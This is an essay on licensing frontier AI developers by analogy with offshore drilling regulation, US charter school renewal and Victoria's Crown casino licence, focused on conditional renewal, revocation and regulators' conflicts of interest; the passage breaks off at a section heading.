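# Licensing AI developers: conditional renewal, revocation, and conflicts of interest in the licensing authority

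## How a renewable licence works, and how a licensing authority comes to have a conflict of interest

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license doctors, banks, casinos, broadcasters, airlines and nuclear power stations, nearly always with conditions. The licensing authority is the body that grants, renews, suspends and revokes licences. A charter is a licence that also sets the terms on which an organisation may exist or operate. Banks hold charters, as do American charter schools, which private boards run on public money. Many licences last for a fixed term. Under conditional renewal, the holder keeps the licence beyond that term only if it meets stated conditions at a review.

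A government that wants private companies to run something valuable or dangerous can use renewable licences to set the terms of entry, monitor the companies and remove those that fail. Since 2023 researchers and legislators have proposed the same system for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Whether an authority ever removes a company depends a good deal on what the authority would lose by doing so, and many authorities have a stake in the business they oversee.

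### The life of a licence

An applicant must first meet entry criteria, typically by showing that it has enough money, competent staff, an honest record and a workable plan. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so the authority can refuse a licence when the evidence is weak, without proving that anything would go wrong. A licence comes with conditions that make the applicant's promises binding. These conditions may cap the scale of the activity, require reports and insurance, or oblige the holder to let inspectors in.

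The authority then monitors the licence holder through inspections, audits, complaints and the holder's own reports. If it is short of staff, it may use delegation, letting a private party, sometimes the licence holder itself, carry out checks on its behalf. The kind of information the authority collects matters as much as how often it checks. The US regulator of offshore drilling collected figures on full losses of control over a well, and companies in the Gulf of Mexico reported no more than eight a year after 2006. Those figures left out warning signs such as "kicks" (unplanned flows of fluid into a well, which can lead to a blowout). CSB (2016), a US Chemical Safety Board report, compared the regulator's figures with the internal records of one drilling contractor, Transocean, whose North American rigs recorded 7 kicks in 2006 and 19 in 2009.

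When a licence comes up for renewal, the holder must prove again that it should have one. This is the main advantage of a fixed term over a permanent licence, because an unconvinced authority can refuse renewal without building a case against the holder. A renewal presumption, whether a rule of law or just a habit, removes most of that advantage, because the authority then renews the licence unless someone shows serious fault.

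Between reviews, the authority can fine the holder, add conditions to the licence, suspend it, or end it early by revoking it. Revocation usually requires the most proof, because by then the holder has built facilities, hired people and taken on customers, relying on the licence.

The holder can normally appeal, and an authority that acts in haste may lose on procedure alone. *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's study of American regulation after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives two examples. A federal court in New Orleans blocked the government's first suspension of deep-water drilling as too broad. The same court later ruled a safety directive void because the regulator had skipped the public consultation that the law requires. Neither defeat freed the drilling companies for long, because the government soon imposed a second suspension with much the same effect and had already put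 many of the directive's requirements into a formal rule.

### Firms, activities and products

A licence can attach to a firm, an activity or a product, which determines what the authority can take away. If it revokes a bank's licence, the bank closes. A drilling permit covers only one well, and withdrawing approval of a medicine leaves the manufacturer free to sell its other products. Periodic renewal suits firms and continuing activities best, because what changes over the years is mostly conduct, such as who is in charge, how much the firm spends on maintenance and whether it reports honestly.

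Unlike registration, disclosure rules or liability, licensing lets an authority refuse permission before an activity begins. Registration requires a firm to tell the authority that it exists and what it is doing, but the authority cannot turn it away. Disclosure rules require a firm to publish or hand over information, and they penalise it for withholding or falsifying that information, but not for the danger of the activity. Liability lets the firm go ahead and makes it pay if someone is hurt. Since a firm cannot pay more than it owns, liability deters poorly where the possible harm exceeds the firm's value. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes support for AI licences to a related worry, that the harm from some advanced systems could be too severe for a regime that acts only afterwards. Governments can combine these instruments, and a licensing authority will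 usually keep a register, require disclosure and leave its licence holders liable for harm.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They buy or rent clusters of thousands of specialised chips, train a model on enormous quantities of data, and release it either through a website or interface they control or as files that anyone can download and alter. Smith shows how licences could attach to each stage, using the partnership between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which supplied the hardware: one licence for Microsoft's data centre, another for OpenAI to train a model there, and a third to put the model into use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three grounds for government intervention, with licensing among the options: dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert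 to make a biological weapon, can arise unexpectedly; developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release; and models spread fast. To identify the relevant models, the paper suggests starting from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and mentions 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic). It concedes that its definition is not yet precise enough for a regulator to use.

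### When the threat of losing a licence works

Some simple arithmetic shows what the threat of revocation has to achieve. The figures are an illustration and describe no actual company. Let *c* be the cost of compliance to an operator, *V* the value to it of keeping its licence, and *q* the chance that a breach loses it the licence. Breaking the rules saves *c* and puts *V* at risk with probability *q*, so an operator that cares only about money complies when

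*c* < *qV*.

If *V* is $10 billion and *c* is $500 million, *q* must exceed 5%.

*q* is the chance that the authority notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it is then willing to act on it. To deter this operator, an authority that detects half of all breaches must revoke the licence in more than one in ten of the cases it detects. Fines reduce the *q* needed: if a breach also carries a 50% chance of a $400 million fine, the operator already expects to lose $200 million, and the necessary *q* drops to 3%. A suspension may not deter at all. If six months without a licence would cost this operator $300 million, even a certain suspension is cheaper than compliance.

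On these numbers, the largest licence holders have the most to lose and so the strongest reason to behave well, but only if the authority would revoke their licences. It revokes a licence only if the harm avoided exceeds its own loss in revenue, jobs, service or standing, the last because it chose the operator. Suppose that revocation would avoid $200 million of harm, and that the authority would lose $50 million by closing a small operator and $2 billion by closing the largest one. It would then revoke only the small operator's licence, and the large operator can work this out in advance. A large operator may also do more harm, so *q* falls with size only where the authority's loss grows faster than the harm does. This is likely where a single company provides most of a service, or most of the public income from it.

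The public shares some of that loss. If revocation would leave a city without electricity, even a disinterested authority would hesitate. The conflict of interest comes from losses to the authority, or to the politicians it answers to, that the public has no reason to mind.

### Four sources of conflict

A licensing authority can have a conflict of interest if it also has a legal or political duty to help the licensed industry grow. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974, had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. There is a milder version of this duty in US offshore oil law, which calls for "expeditious and orderly development" of the seabed's resources, subject to environmental safeguards.

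Another source of conflict is revenue from the licensed activity, such as royalties, gambling taxes or auction proceeds. The money may go to the treasury rather than the authority's own budget, but ministers and legislators will notice if it stops.

Fees can also create a conflict of interest. If the authority pays its staff from licence fees, it shrinks when it loses a licence holder. The evidence is more favourable to fees than this theory would suggest. Britain's offshore safety regulator has aimed since 1999 to recover its full costs from the companies it oversees, charging by the inspector's hour. According to CSB, a consultancy that studied the change found that inspectors afterwards issued more improvement and prohibition notices and brought more prosecutions, while most of the companies interviewed saw no damage to their relationship with the regulator. Accidents were too rare for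 the study to show any effect on safety. An hourly charge at least ties the regulator's income to the time it spends on scrutiny, whereas a flat fee per licence ties it to the number of licence holders. Funding from the legislature does not remove the dependence on industry either, because companies can lobby legislators to underfund their regulator.

Political aims are the last source of conflict and the hardest to identify. A government may want cheap fuel, jobs in a marginal district, friendly news coverage or early access to a technology, and the licence holder may be able to provide it.

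### The Minerals Management Service

The standard American example of the revenue conflict is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. James Watt, then Secretary of the Interior, created it in 1982 by moving functions from two older agencies. He wanted more drilling, but he also needed to fix royalty collection, because a commission had just found that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in uncollected royalties. Offshore leasing later became the federal treasury's second largest source of revenue, according to CSB.

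On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). The presidential commission on the spill agreed that the agency's missions conflicted, finding that "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). By late 2011 three bodies had replaced MMS, one for leasing, one for safety and environmental enforcement, and one for revenue.

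Critics of MMS could also point to a 2008 report by the department's inspector general, which said that employees had taken gifts from energy companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The scandal is weaker evidence that the industry had captured rig inspectors than people tend to assume. Carrigan notes that the accused worked in or around a programme of roughly 50 people that accepted royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. The programme belonged to the revenue division, which operated from Colorado, while the inspectors and engineers worked mostly in Louisiana.

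He doubts that the break-up did much. Royalty collection was already a separate organisation. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and a task force identified 49 points at which they depended on each other. One official promised that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle things. The Chemical Safety Board also found the separation weak, because both bureaus still answered to the Secretary of the Interior, who remained responsible for production, and the head of safety was three levels below the Secretary, as the head of MMS had been. In hearings in 2011 and 2012, members of Congress again pressed the regulator to approve drilling permits faster.

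The successor agencies are no longer fully separate. The Interior Department announced in April 2026 that it would recombine leasing and safety. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July, creating a single Marine Minerals Administration. The conflict between granting leases and policing them has therefore returned. The conflict between collecting royalties and inspecting rigs has not fully returned, because the revenue office remains outside the new agency, under a different assistant secretary.

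The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that having two bureaus duplicated management and slowed coordination, that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures. The last point is incomplete, given what the presidential commission wrote about MMS. The order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which it lists as a benefit and which is plainly a promotional aim. An industry association quoted in AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) welcomed the prospect of fewer inconsistencies and delays. Senior Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, according to Northey and Stevenson's *Dems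 request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

It is too early for evidence on accidents, but the pressure to lease is easier to document. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf (Schuler, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, 2026). The new agency also scheduled the country's first deep-sea mining lease sale for 19 November 2026 (Legal 500, *MMA To Open Bidding For First-Ever Deep-Sea Mineral Leases*, 2026).

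### Capture, and the usual remedies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as pay subsidies, support prices and keep competitors away. A few firms with a great deal at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so the firms tend to get the regulation they want. Occupational licensing was one of his examples. If Stigler is right, established companies may welcome an entry requirement from the start. Smith has a similar worry about AI, that complex licensing rules could lock in a handful of powerful developers.

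The history of MMS fits Stigler's theory only in part, as Carrigan points out. The oil industry wanted more drilling, but so did nearly everyone else. Between 1982 and 1995 the agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 they testified at one, and it mostly concerned drilling on land. In Gallup polls, Americans put economic growth ahead of environmental protection by 15 percentage points in early 2010, and by 18 in March 2011, less than a year after the explosion. In favouring production, the agency was doing what presidents, Congress and much of the public asked of it. A follower of Stigler could reply, with some justification, that the industry had helped to shape those preferences, and that voters who put growth first have not asked for weak inspections. But the difference between industry influence and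 political demand matters in practice, because a ban on gifts does not address pressure from a minister who wants more oil.

The usual remedies address different parts of the problem. Criteria fixed in law leave the authority less room to excuse a favoured operator, and published reasons for each renewal make such excuses easier to spot. Limits on gifts and on moving between regulator and industry target capture in the narrow sense. Independent auditors and courts give outsiders a way to make the authority act. Graduated penalties, or a plan for someone else to take over the service, reduce what the authority loses by acting and so make its threat of revocation more credible. Reformers most often ask for the safety function to be taken away from whoever promotes the industry or collects its money.

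How the separation is made affects how long it lasts. Interior Secretary Salazar divided the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by order, and sixteen years later another secretary's order undid much of the work. In 1977, Congress moved mine safety enforcement from the Interior Department to the Department of Labor by statute, on the ground that Interior was pursuing maximum production. That separation lasted, but Congress left the new agency to the ordinary yearly budget process. The agency's funding peaked in 1979 at $355 million, adjusted for inflation, and had fallen 15% by 2007, when the country was mining nearly twice as much coal as in 1973.

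## Charter schools in the United States: renewal tied to measured performance

American charter schools operate under fixed-term contracts and are exempt from many of the rules that bind ordinary public schools. The first state law permitting them passed in 1991. More than 8,100 charter schools now teach over 3.7 million pupils, according to *Structuring Charter School Accountability* (Smith, Zimmer and Kho, 2026).

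If measurement can make renewal decisions firm and impartial anywhere, it should do so for charter schools, which are close to a best case for conditional renewal. The authorities oversee many schools doing much the same work, the pupils sit the same state tests every year, and a city can lose one school without losing its school system.

### The contract and the renewal decision

A charter school's licensing authority is its authoriser, which may be a school district, a state board, a university or a non-profit organisation, depending on the state. Districts oversee 47% of charter schools nationally and 81% in California. The authoriser screens proposals for new schools, monitors the ones that open and, when the contract runs out, either renews it or closes the school. The usual term is five years. Many states allow shorter or longer renewals, but NACSA (2026), the national association of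 authorisers, says there is little research on whether a shorter term makes a school improve.

Contracts usually set academic, financial and organisational targets. Academic targets cover test results, pupils' year-to-year progress and graduation. Financial targets cover cash, debt and clean audits. Organisational targets cover compliance with the law, including fair admissions and services for disabled pupils. The Colorado Charter School Institute's *Charter Renewal Case Study* (2021) says that renewal "must be earned" on all three counts.

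An authoriser that follows NACSA's *Charter School Renewal Application and Guidance* first gives the school a public report on its whole record and its prospects for renewal. The school then formally applies, and the authoriser decides early enough for families to find another school if they need one. In Colorado, *C.R.S. Section 22-30.5-110* requires the application to report progress against the goals in the contract and disclose the school's spending. The local school board must normally vote by 1 February of the year the charter expires.

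California's system is looser. The founders' original petition also serves as the contract, and a district must approve any petition that meets the legal requirements, even if it lacks the staff to oversee the school. Smith and colleagues write that state law gives the authoriser no clear power to order specific improvements between renewals. Often its only real sanction for poor teaching is to revoke the charter, which is so drastic that authorisers reserve it for extreme cases.

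### California's tiers and Ohio's three strikes

California narrowed its authorisers' discretion over renewals in 2019 with a law known as AB 1505. The state sorts charter schools into high, middle and low performers using test scores, the progress of pupils learning English, graduation rates, preparation for college and careers, chronic absence and suspensions. A high performer can get a new term of up to seven years and a middle performer gets five. The law generally bars authorisers from renewing a low performer, and any exception lasts two years at most.

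In 2025 California placed 185 of 1,159 schools (16%) in the top category, 917 (79%) in the middle and 57 (5%) at the bottom. About three-quarters of the state's charter schools come up for renewal between late 2024 and 2027, and Smith and colleagues expect few to fail on performance. For the 95% above the bottom category, the academic part of the review now leans towards renewal, somewhat like the renewal presumption for American broadcasters.

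Ohio goes further and closes some schools by operation of law, whatever their authorisers think of them. (Ohio's own terms for charter schools and authorisers are "community schools" and "sponsors".) The state awards each school one to five stars overall and on several components, such as achievement, which reflects test results, and gap closing, which reflects differences between groups of pupils. A separate "value-added" measure estimates how much the pupils gained. The Dayton Daily News' *Two local charter schools get first strike from state* sets out the combinations that earn a strike:

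| Grades taught | Results that earn a strike |
|---|---|
| Kindergarten to 3 | 1 star for early literacy, *or* fewer than 2 stars overall |
| 4 to 8 | 1 star for achievement and 1 for value added, *or* 2 stars or fewer overall and 1 for value added |
| 10 to 12 | 1 star for achievement and 1 or 2 for gap closing, *or* fewer than 2 stars overall and 1 for value added |

A school with three strikes must close. Its first two years do not count, and schools that mainly serve disabled pupils are exempt.

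Dayton Leadership Academy, which had 540 pupils, received its first strike on its results for 2024–25. It teaches pupils up to eighth grade, so the middle row applies. Its one star for achievement and one for value added were enough for a strike, and so were its two stars overall combined with the one for value added. Yet the same year's report card gave the school three stars out of five for progress. The ratings probably differ because the closure rule uses only the latest year's data and counts only pupils who have been enrolled for two years. Tess Mitchner Asinjo, the school's executive director, said the strike was a surprise and pointed to mid-year exam scores that were up 10%.

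Ohio's closure rule affects very few schools. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *2024-2025 Ohio Community Schools Annual Report* (2025) lists 15 of 340 schools as at risk of closure, although only 48.2% of charter schools on the ordinary report card earned three stars, the level that meets state expectations. A school can miss that level every year without getting a strike.

### How often schools lose their charters

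National figures on refused renewals are old. *Charter School Closings Trending Downward* (Cavanagh, 2012) reports that authorisers closed 12.6% of the schools they reviewed for renewal in 2008–09, 8.8% in 2009–10 and 6.2% in 2010–11. Cavanagh could not tell whether schools had improved or authorisers had become more lenient. More recently, an industry body quoted by K-12 Dive said that closures of all kinds averaged 3.3% of charter schools a year over the past decade. If a fifth of schools face renewal each year and the 6.2% rate still holds, refusals close about 1.2% of schools annually, a little over a third of all closures.

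Farrell (2025) reports that 94 charter schools had closed in North Carolina by mid-2025. Of these, 55 gave up their charters, 23 of them before opening. The state revoked 22 charters, mostly after financial or compliance failures, and refused to renew 16, mostly after poor academic results. This pattern fits the difference in what an authority has to prove, since a regulator can bring a case over missing money at any time but tends to leave weak teaching until the contract ends.

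Nationally, academic failure accounts for few closures. The Network for Public Education, an advocacy group critical of charter schools, attributes 13.7% of recent closures to academic problems and 21.6% to fraud or mismanagement, in figures that NEPC reproduces. Smith and colleagues cite the same group's finding that low enrolment caused nearly 47%. More charter schools therefore close because too few parents enrol their children than because authorisers shut them. In California, closures jump in a school's fifth year, when the first renewal falls due, so the review does remove some schools, but nearly a quarter of the state's charter schools close before then.

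An authoriser may renew a school's charter under community pressure even when the measurements clearly support closing it. Kato Public Charter School in Mankato, Minnesota, met only half of its academic and operational goals, and its authoriser, the non-profit Novation Education Opportunities, spent four years trying to improve it. In 2019 the authoriser decided against renewal. The school appealed and community members spoke up for it. The authoriser was unwilling to act over their objections, and in 2020 it granted the school three more years. By 2024 the school again faced the loss of its charter, according to the Star Tribune's *More Minnesota charter schools are facing possible termination*.

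### The CREDO studies and research on authorisers

The largest comparison of charter schools with ordinary public schools comes from CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University. *As a Matter of Fact* (Raymond, Woodworth and colleagues, 2023) compared the test progress of more than 1.85 million charter pupils with that of closely matched pupils at ordinary schools between 2014 and 2019. The data covered 29 states, Washington DC and New York City, according to the Hoover Institution. K-12 Dive reported that charter pupils gained, on average, the equivalent of 16 extra days of learning in reading and 6 in maths, based on a 180-day school year.

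These effects are small when converted into standard deviations. NYPAN's *The Right-Wing Think Tank That the Charter School Industry Relies On*, a hostile article, gives them as 0.028 in reading and 0.011 in maths. An effect of 0.028 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Ferrare (2023), in *NEPC Review*, also called the average effects small, and noted that they varied widely between types of school and groups of pupils. The study was not an experiment, so it could not fully account for whatever leads some families to choose a charter school. NEPC, the education policy centre that published Ferrare's review, listed this first among its cautions.

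The reason charter schools improved between CREDO's studies matters more for conditional renewal. CREDO's director, Margaret Raymond, said the improvement came from existing schools getting better, not from newer, better schools (The Hechinger Report's *Charter schools have improved in the past 15 years*). The prospect of review may have pushed schools to improve, but the study cannot determine whether renewal played a part because, as CREDO (2023) acknowledges, its method reveals little about how regulation affects individual schools.

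CREDO's *Lights Off* (2017) examined 1,522 low-performing schools, 318 of them charter schools, that closed in 26 states between 2006 and 2013 (NJPSA's *Study Seeks to Show Impact of School Closure Decision Making on Students*). After the closures, pupils who moved to better schools learned faster than pupils in low-performing schools that stayed open. Among Hispanic pupils who moved to better schools, the gain in maths was equal to 74 days of learning, according to Education Week (2017).

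Most displaced pupils did not move to better schools. Gaertner and Kirshner, in *NEPC Review*, argue that the report gives too little prominence to the shortage of better schools nearby, which caused most of these pupils' results to fall. They also doubt that the matching was good enough to support separate conclusions about charter pupils. NEPC notes that, among schools with equal academic results, those with more minority and low-income pupils were more likely to close. An authoriser may hesitate to close a bad school for the pupils' sake, if the only places available are in schools that are no better.

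The type of authoriser seems to matter less than one might expect. Smith and colleagues review half a dozen studies and find that pupils do about equally well under districts, state bodies and universities, but some of the studies found lower or more uneven results under non-profit authorisers. In California, each type's share of closures roughly matches its share of schools. But these averages can look respectable even if a few authorisers do almost no oversight.

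### Fees, competition and the choice of authoriser

Authorisers commonly take a share of each school's revenue to pay for oversight. In California this is up to 1%, or up to 3% if the authoriser also provides rent-free premises. Smith and colleagues estimate that a 1% fee brings in about $11,000 for every 100 pupils. A district that oversees one school of 200 pupils therefore gets $22,000, too little to employ anyone full-time. Nearly half of California's 330 authorisers oversee a single school. At the same rate, an online operator with 10,000 pupils would bring in $1.1 million. The fee therefore underfunds the oversight of small schools, and an authoriser loses the most revenue if it closes its largest school.

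A district also competes with the charter schools it licenses, because public funding follows a pupil who leaves for a charter school. This gives the district a reason to refuse good schools. Under California's 2019 law, a district may consider a new charter school's financial effect on the community when deciding whether to approve it, but may not refuse renewal on general grounds of community interest.

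Online schools separate the two conflicts of interest, because a small district that licenses a school recruiting across a whole region collects the fee while other districts lose the pupils. Oro Grande, a California district, has licensed eight charter schools for every 100 pupils in its own schools. State analysts identified 14 small districts in 2022–23 whose virtual charter schools enrolled far more pupils than the districts did, according to LAist.

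Where several authorisers can license the same school, the school can look for a lenient one. Officials in Ohio call this "sponsor hopping". A school there needs the education department's approval to change authoriser if it has fewer than three stars for both achievement and progress. A school with at least three stars on either measure can generally move freely, whatever its current authoriser thinks of it. AI developers could also look for a lenient verifier under proposals to let them choose among competing private ones.

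### A3 Education

The best-known failure of this system is A3 Education, which operated 19 charter schools in California whose pupils studied outside the classroom. Small districts approved the schools and relied on the fees to balance their budgets, according to Fensterwald's *Dozens of fixes proposed to deter more mega-cases of charter school fraud* (2024). One such district, Dehesa in San Diego County, had a single school and 84 pupils of its own and licensed three A3 schools.

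In 2019 prosecutors charged 11 people, including the former superintendent of the Dehesa school district, in a scheme that involved fabricated enrolment. They accused the superintendent of billing A3's charter schools for oversight that never took place, and the district attorney said the $2 million in fees exceeded the district's annual payroll (CSBA's *Charter school networks criminal misuse of funds addressed in new legislation*). A3's executives accepted four years of house arrest and promised to repay $37 million.

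Under the fee rule, districts profited from the fraud whether or not they knew of it. A school's revenue rises with enrolment, so at $11,000 a pupil, each invented pupil brought the authorising district between $110 and $330. Checking the rolls would have cost the district money, and removing invented pupils would have reduced its fee income. Still, most of the districts may simply have been duped. Fensterwald mentions a lack of capacity and expertise before a lack of motivation, and only one superintendent faced charges.

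Two years before the indictments, the California State Auditor (2017) reported that some districts were using exceptions in the law to license schools outside their own borders. The districts gained revenue this way without answering to voters in the places where the schools operated. The districts the auditors visited could not show that they had limited their fees.

In 2019, legislators barred charter schools from locating outside the authorising district, with a temporary exception for existing schools, and stopped new schools of A3's type from opening. They later extended the ban on new schools, and it expired on 1 January 2026. A task force under the State Controller, with goals set by a court, later made 20 recommendations, most of them about audits. In CapRadio's *California task force proposes new charter school oversight* (2024), San Diego's district attorney described a loophole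 that let a charter school dismiss an auditor who found signs of mismanagement. To address this, the task force proposed requiring departing auditors to explain to the Controller and the school board why they left.

AB 84, a bill that would have reduced the incentive directly, failed to pass in 2025. Under the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Education Committee, a district with fewer than 2,500 pupils could have licensed schools of A3's type only if their total enrolment did not exceed its own. At the 1% rate, this would have limited the fee for a district the size of Dehesa to about $9,000. Opponents argued that the caps would harm well-run programmes. The legislature passed a rival bill, SB 414, which concentrated on audits and authorisers' capacity, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unworkable and expensive. In January 2026 he proposed stricter audit rules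 for all public schools, but no funding for authorisers to carry them out.

A cap based on district size would not have prevented every such case. Twin Rivers Unified collected $12.9 million as the authoriser of Highlands Community Charter. State-commissioned reviewers later reported that Highlands had used public money to teach ineligible students and to pay for employees' car repairs. Myrna Castrejón, head of the state's charter school association, told LA School Report that the district had "a lot to be accountable for as well".

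### Ohio's ratings of its authorisers

Sixteen states can penalise an authoriser that does its job badly, and Ohio has one of the most elaborate systems for this. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3314.016 Community school sponsor evaluations; sponsoring additional schools* (2025) requires the education department to score each authoriser on its schools' academic results, its compliance with the law and the quality of its practices, all weighted equally. The overall rating is exemplary, effective, ineffective or poor. An authoriser rated ineffective cannot take on new schools. An authoriser loses its authority after three ineffective ratings in a row or a single rating of poor. The state's own sponsorship office then takes over its schools for up to two years, so they can stay open while they look for a new authoriser.

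In 2016, none of Ohio's 65 authorisers was rated exemplary, 5 were effective and 39 were ineffective, which leaves 21 in the lowest category (Faust, 2016, *No Charter Sponsors Received Ohio's Highest Rating*). By 2025 only 18 authorisers remained, all rated effective or exemplary. The number of charter schools fell from 373 in 2015–16 to 313 in 2019–20 and has since recovered to 340. Ohio seems to have removed many weak authorisers without ruining the sector, though some of the 47 that left may have done so voluntarily.

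The scoring has also become more lenient. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Sponsor Webinar Fall 2025* (2025) explains that, under the 2018–19 rules, an authoriser with no points on one component could be rated no higher than ineffective. The law now forbids the department to rate an authoriser ineffective for that reason alone, even if the component is the academic one. Evaluations are also less frequent. Authorisers rated exemplary are exempt for five years and those rated effective for three, and in 2024–25 the department evaluated only one authoriser. The department must still publish academic data for all of them every year.

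All 18 authorisers have good ratings, although most of the ordinary charter schools they oversee fall below three stars. Two-thirds of an authoriser's score comes from compliance and good practice, which it can achieve with careful paperwork. An authoriser may still do excellent work with schools whose pupils arrive far behind, and 78% of those schools met the state's standard for progress. Ravitch (2026), in *Stephen Dyer*, blames lax oversight for scandals and corruption in Ohio's charter schools, although she criticises the whole system more than the ratings.

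The department also has an internal conflict of interest, because it rates authorisers and its own sponsorship office is one of them. The law requires a rating for that office but exempts the office from the restrictions on taking new schools. Outside contractors help with the scoring, which reduces the risk of favouritism but does not remove it.

### Gaming, narrow measures and the case for judgement

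School staff have a reason to tamper with test results that can close their school. In September 2026 the Ohio department flagged unusual results at 52 schools after Columbus City Schools reported problems at two high schools. The signs at those two schools included last-minute changes to answers and struggling pupils who suddenly got difficult questions right. Of the 52 schools, 37 were charter schools, roughly one in nine of Ohio's total. WVXU's *Ohio's public schools showed improved grades in 2025-26 state report cards* (2026) reported that the state had invalidated the spring results at all 52, though the anomalies affected only about 8,500 of 2.4 million tests.

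This is suggestive, but it does not prove cheating. The department asked the schools to explain their data by 18 September and had made no individual findings of misconduct when it named them. The founder of T-Squared Honors Academy objected to being named without such findings, and another operator, Performance Academies, said it had full confidence in its pupils' results (News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio flags spring testing data at 17 Northeast Ohio schools*). Average scores also vary more at small schools, and 15 of the flagged schools belonged to ordinary districts. Supporters of testing can add that a statistical review flagged these schools, and that no comparable check exists for an inspector's general impression of a school.

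The choice of performance measure may matter more than deliberate cheating. Ohio gives a separate report card to schools that mainly serve pupils who have dropped out or might do so, and 98.8% of these schools met or exceeded its overall standard in 2024–25. A school qualifies if more than half of its pupils are in a dropout programme. Separate treatment is reasonable, since a school for returning dropouts should not be held to the graduation rate of a suburban high school. But a school with 49% of its pupils in the programme faces a far harsher test than one with 51%. Dayton Leadership Academy's conflicting progress scores also show how much results depend on how the measure is defined. Anyone can reproduce the calculation, but someone has to choose which years and pupils to include, and schools and authorisers can lobby over those choices.

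Academic measures would not have caught A3's fraud either, because it was in the enrolment figures. An authoriser has to investigate to find such fraud, and a renewal formula does not give it the staff or the motive to investigate.

An alternative is to trust the authoriser's judgement, and some evidence supports this. Smith and colleagues cite research from other states which found that authorisers' assessments of applications predicted how well the schools later performed. Other studies they cite found that authorisers preferred familiar types of school and turned down a disproportionate share of applicants from marginalised racial groups. California's limits on discretion at entry may guard against that bias but also let in some weaker schools, which the authoriser must then be willing to close.

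## Crown's casinos in Australia: a licence holder found unsuitable and allowed to continue

The Australian state of Victoria has only one casino, so closing it would leave the state with none. Crown Melbourne has held the exclusive licence since 1993. In October 2021 an official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence (2021), found Crown unfit to hold that licence, but the casino stayed open. Victoria gave the company about two years to reform and passed a law that would cancel the licence automatically unless the regulator became convinced that Crown had changed.

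### The suitability test

Casino law in Victoria is based on the idea of a "suitable person". The Royal Commission explains that the regulator can grant a licence only if it thinks the applicant and each of its associates are suitable to be involved in running a casino. Associates are the people and companies with influence over the operator, such as a parent company. Testing them prevents a doubtful owner from running a casino through a respectable subsidiary.

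The present regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), lists the minimum it expects of an operator in its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024): obey the law, act honestly, deter crime, avoid exploiting gamblers, work to reduce gambling harm and cooperate fully with regulators. The operator must also have enough money to keep the casino viable. The VGCCC calls suitability a value judgement and "not a mathematical exercise", so its test is the opposite of Ohio's closure rule for charter schools. A casino cannot pass on a formula alone, but no particular result obliges the regulator to act.

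The operator has to remain suitable after it gets the licence. The regulator may cancel or suspend the licence if the operator becomes unsuitable or the licence no longer serves the public interest. The regulator reviewed Crown periodically, completing its third review in 2003 and its sixth in 2018, but Crown did not have to win its licence again every few years. The licence continued unless the regulator chose to act.

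### The inquiries of 2021

By the time of the 2018 review, China had arrested a group of Crown's employees, and there were allegations of money laundering at the Melbourne casino. The regulator was still investigating the arrests when it finished the review, and according to the VGCCC, Crown had hindered the investigation.

The first full inquiry took place in another state, New South Wales, where Crown had nominated a subsidiary to run a new casino in Sydney. The state asked Patricia Bergin, a former judge, to examine whether the subsidiary was suitable. In February 2021 she found that it was not, and that Crown Melbourne was an unsuitable associate. Her reasons included money laundering at the Melbourne and Perth casinos, the management failures behind the arrests in China, and Crown's dealings with junkets, which had exposed the Melbourne casino to organised crime. Junkets are businesses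 that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino in return for commission. Bergin's recommendations, which the Royal Commission reproduces, included making the prevention of money laundering an explicit aim of casino law.

Victoria set up its own royal commission later that month, led by the former federal judge Ray Finkelstein. He found that Crown had ignored or assisted money laundering, helped wealthy customers break foreign currency laws, underpaid casino tax, encouraged people to gamble beyond their means and given regulators false information. He blamed the board, senior executives, the company's lawyers and the influence of its former executive chairman. The Royal Commission found Crown unsuitable and said that "No other finding was open" once these facts emerged.

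Finkelstein found the choice of penalty much harder. He dismissed a fine or a letter of censure as inadequate, since the largest fine the law allowed was A$1 million. He also accepted that the integrity of the licensing system called for cancellation. Focus Gaming News' *Crown Melbourne's casino licence should be cancelled, inquiry hears* reported that Adrian Finanzio, the barrister assisting the inquiry, had argued for cancellation. But Finkelstein recommended that Crown keep operating under supervision, because it had already begun a reform programme that he thought would probably succeed and then benefit Victoria. The government accepted all 33 of his recommendations, according to SBS.

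Xavier Connor's official report of 1983, written before the casino existed, recommended a power to cancel a casino licence. But Connor worried that the power would be less effective than it looked, according to the Royal Commission.

### Why Victoria replaced its regulator

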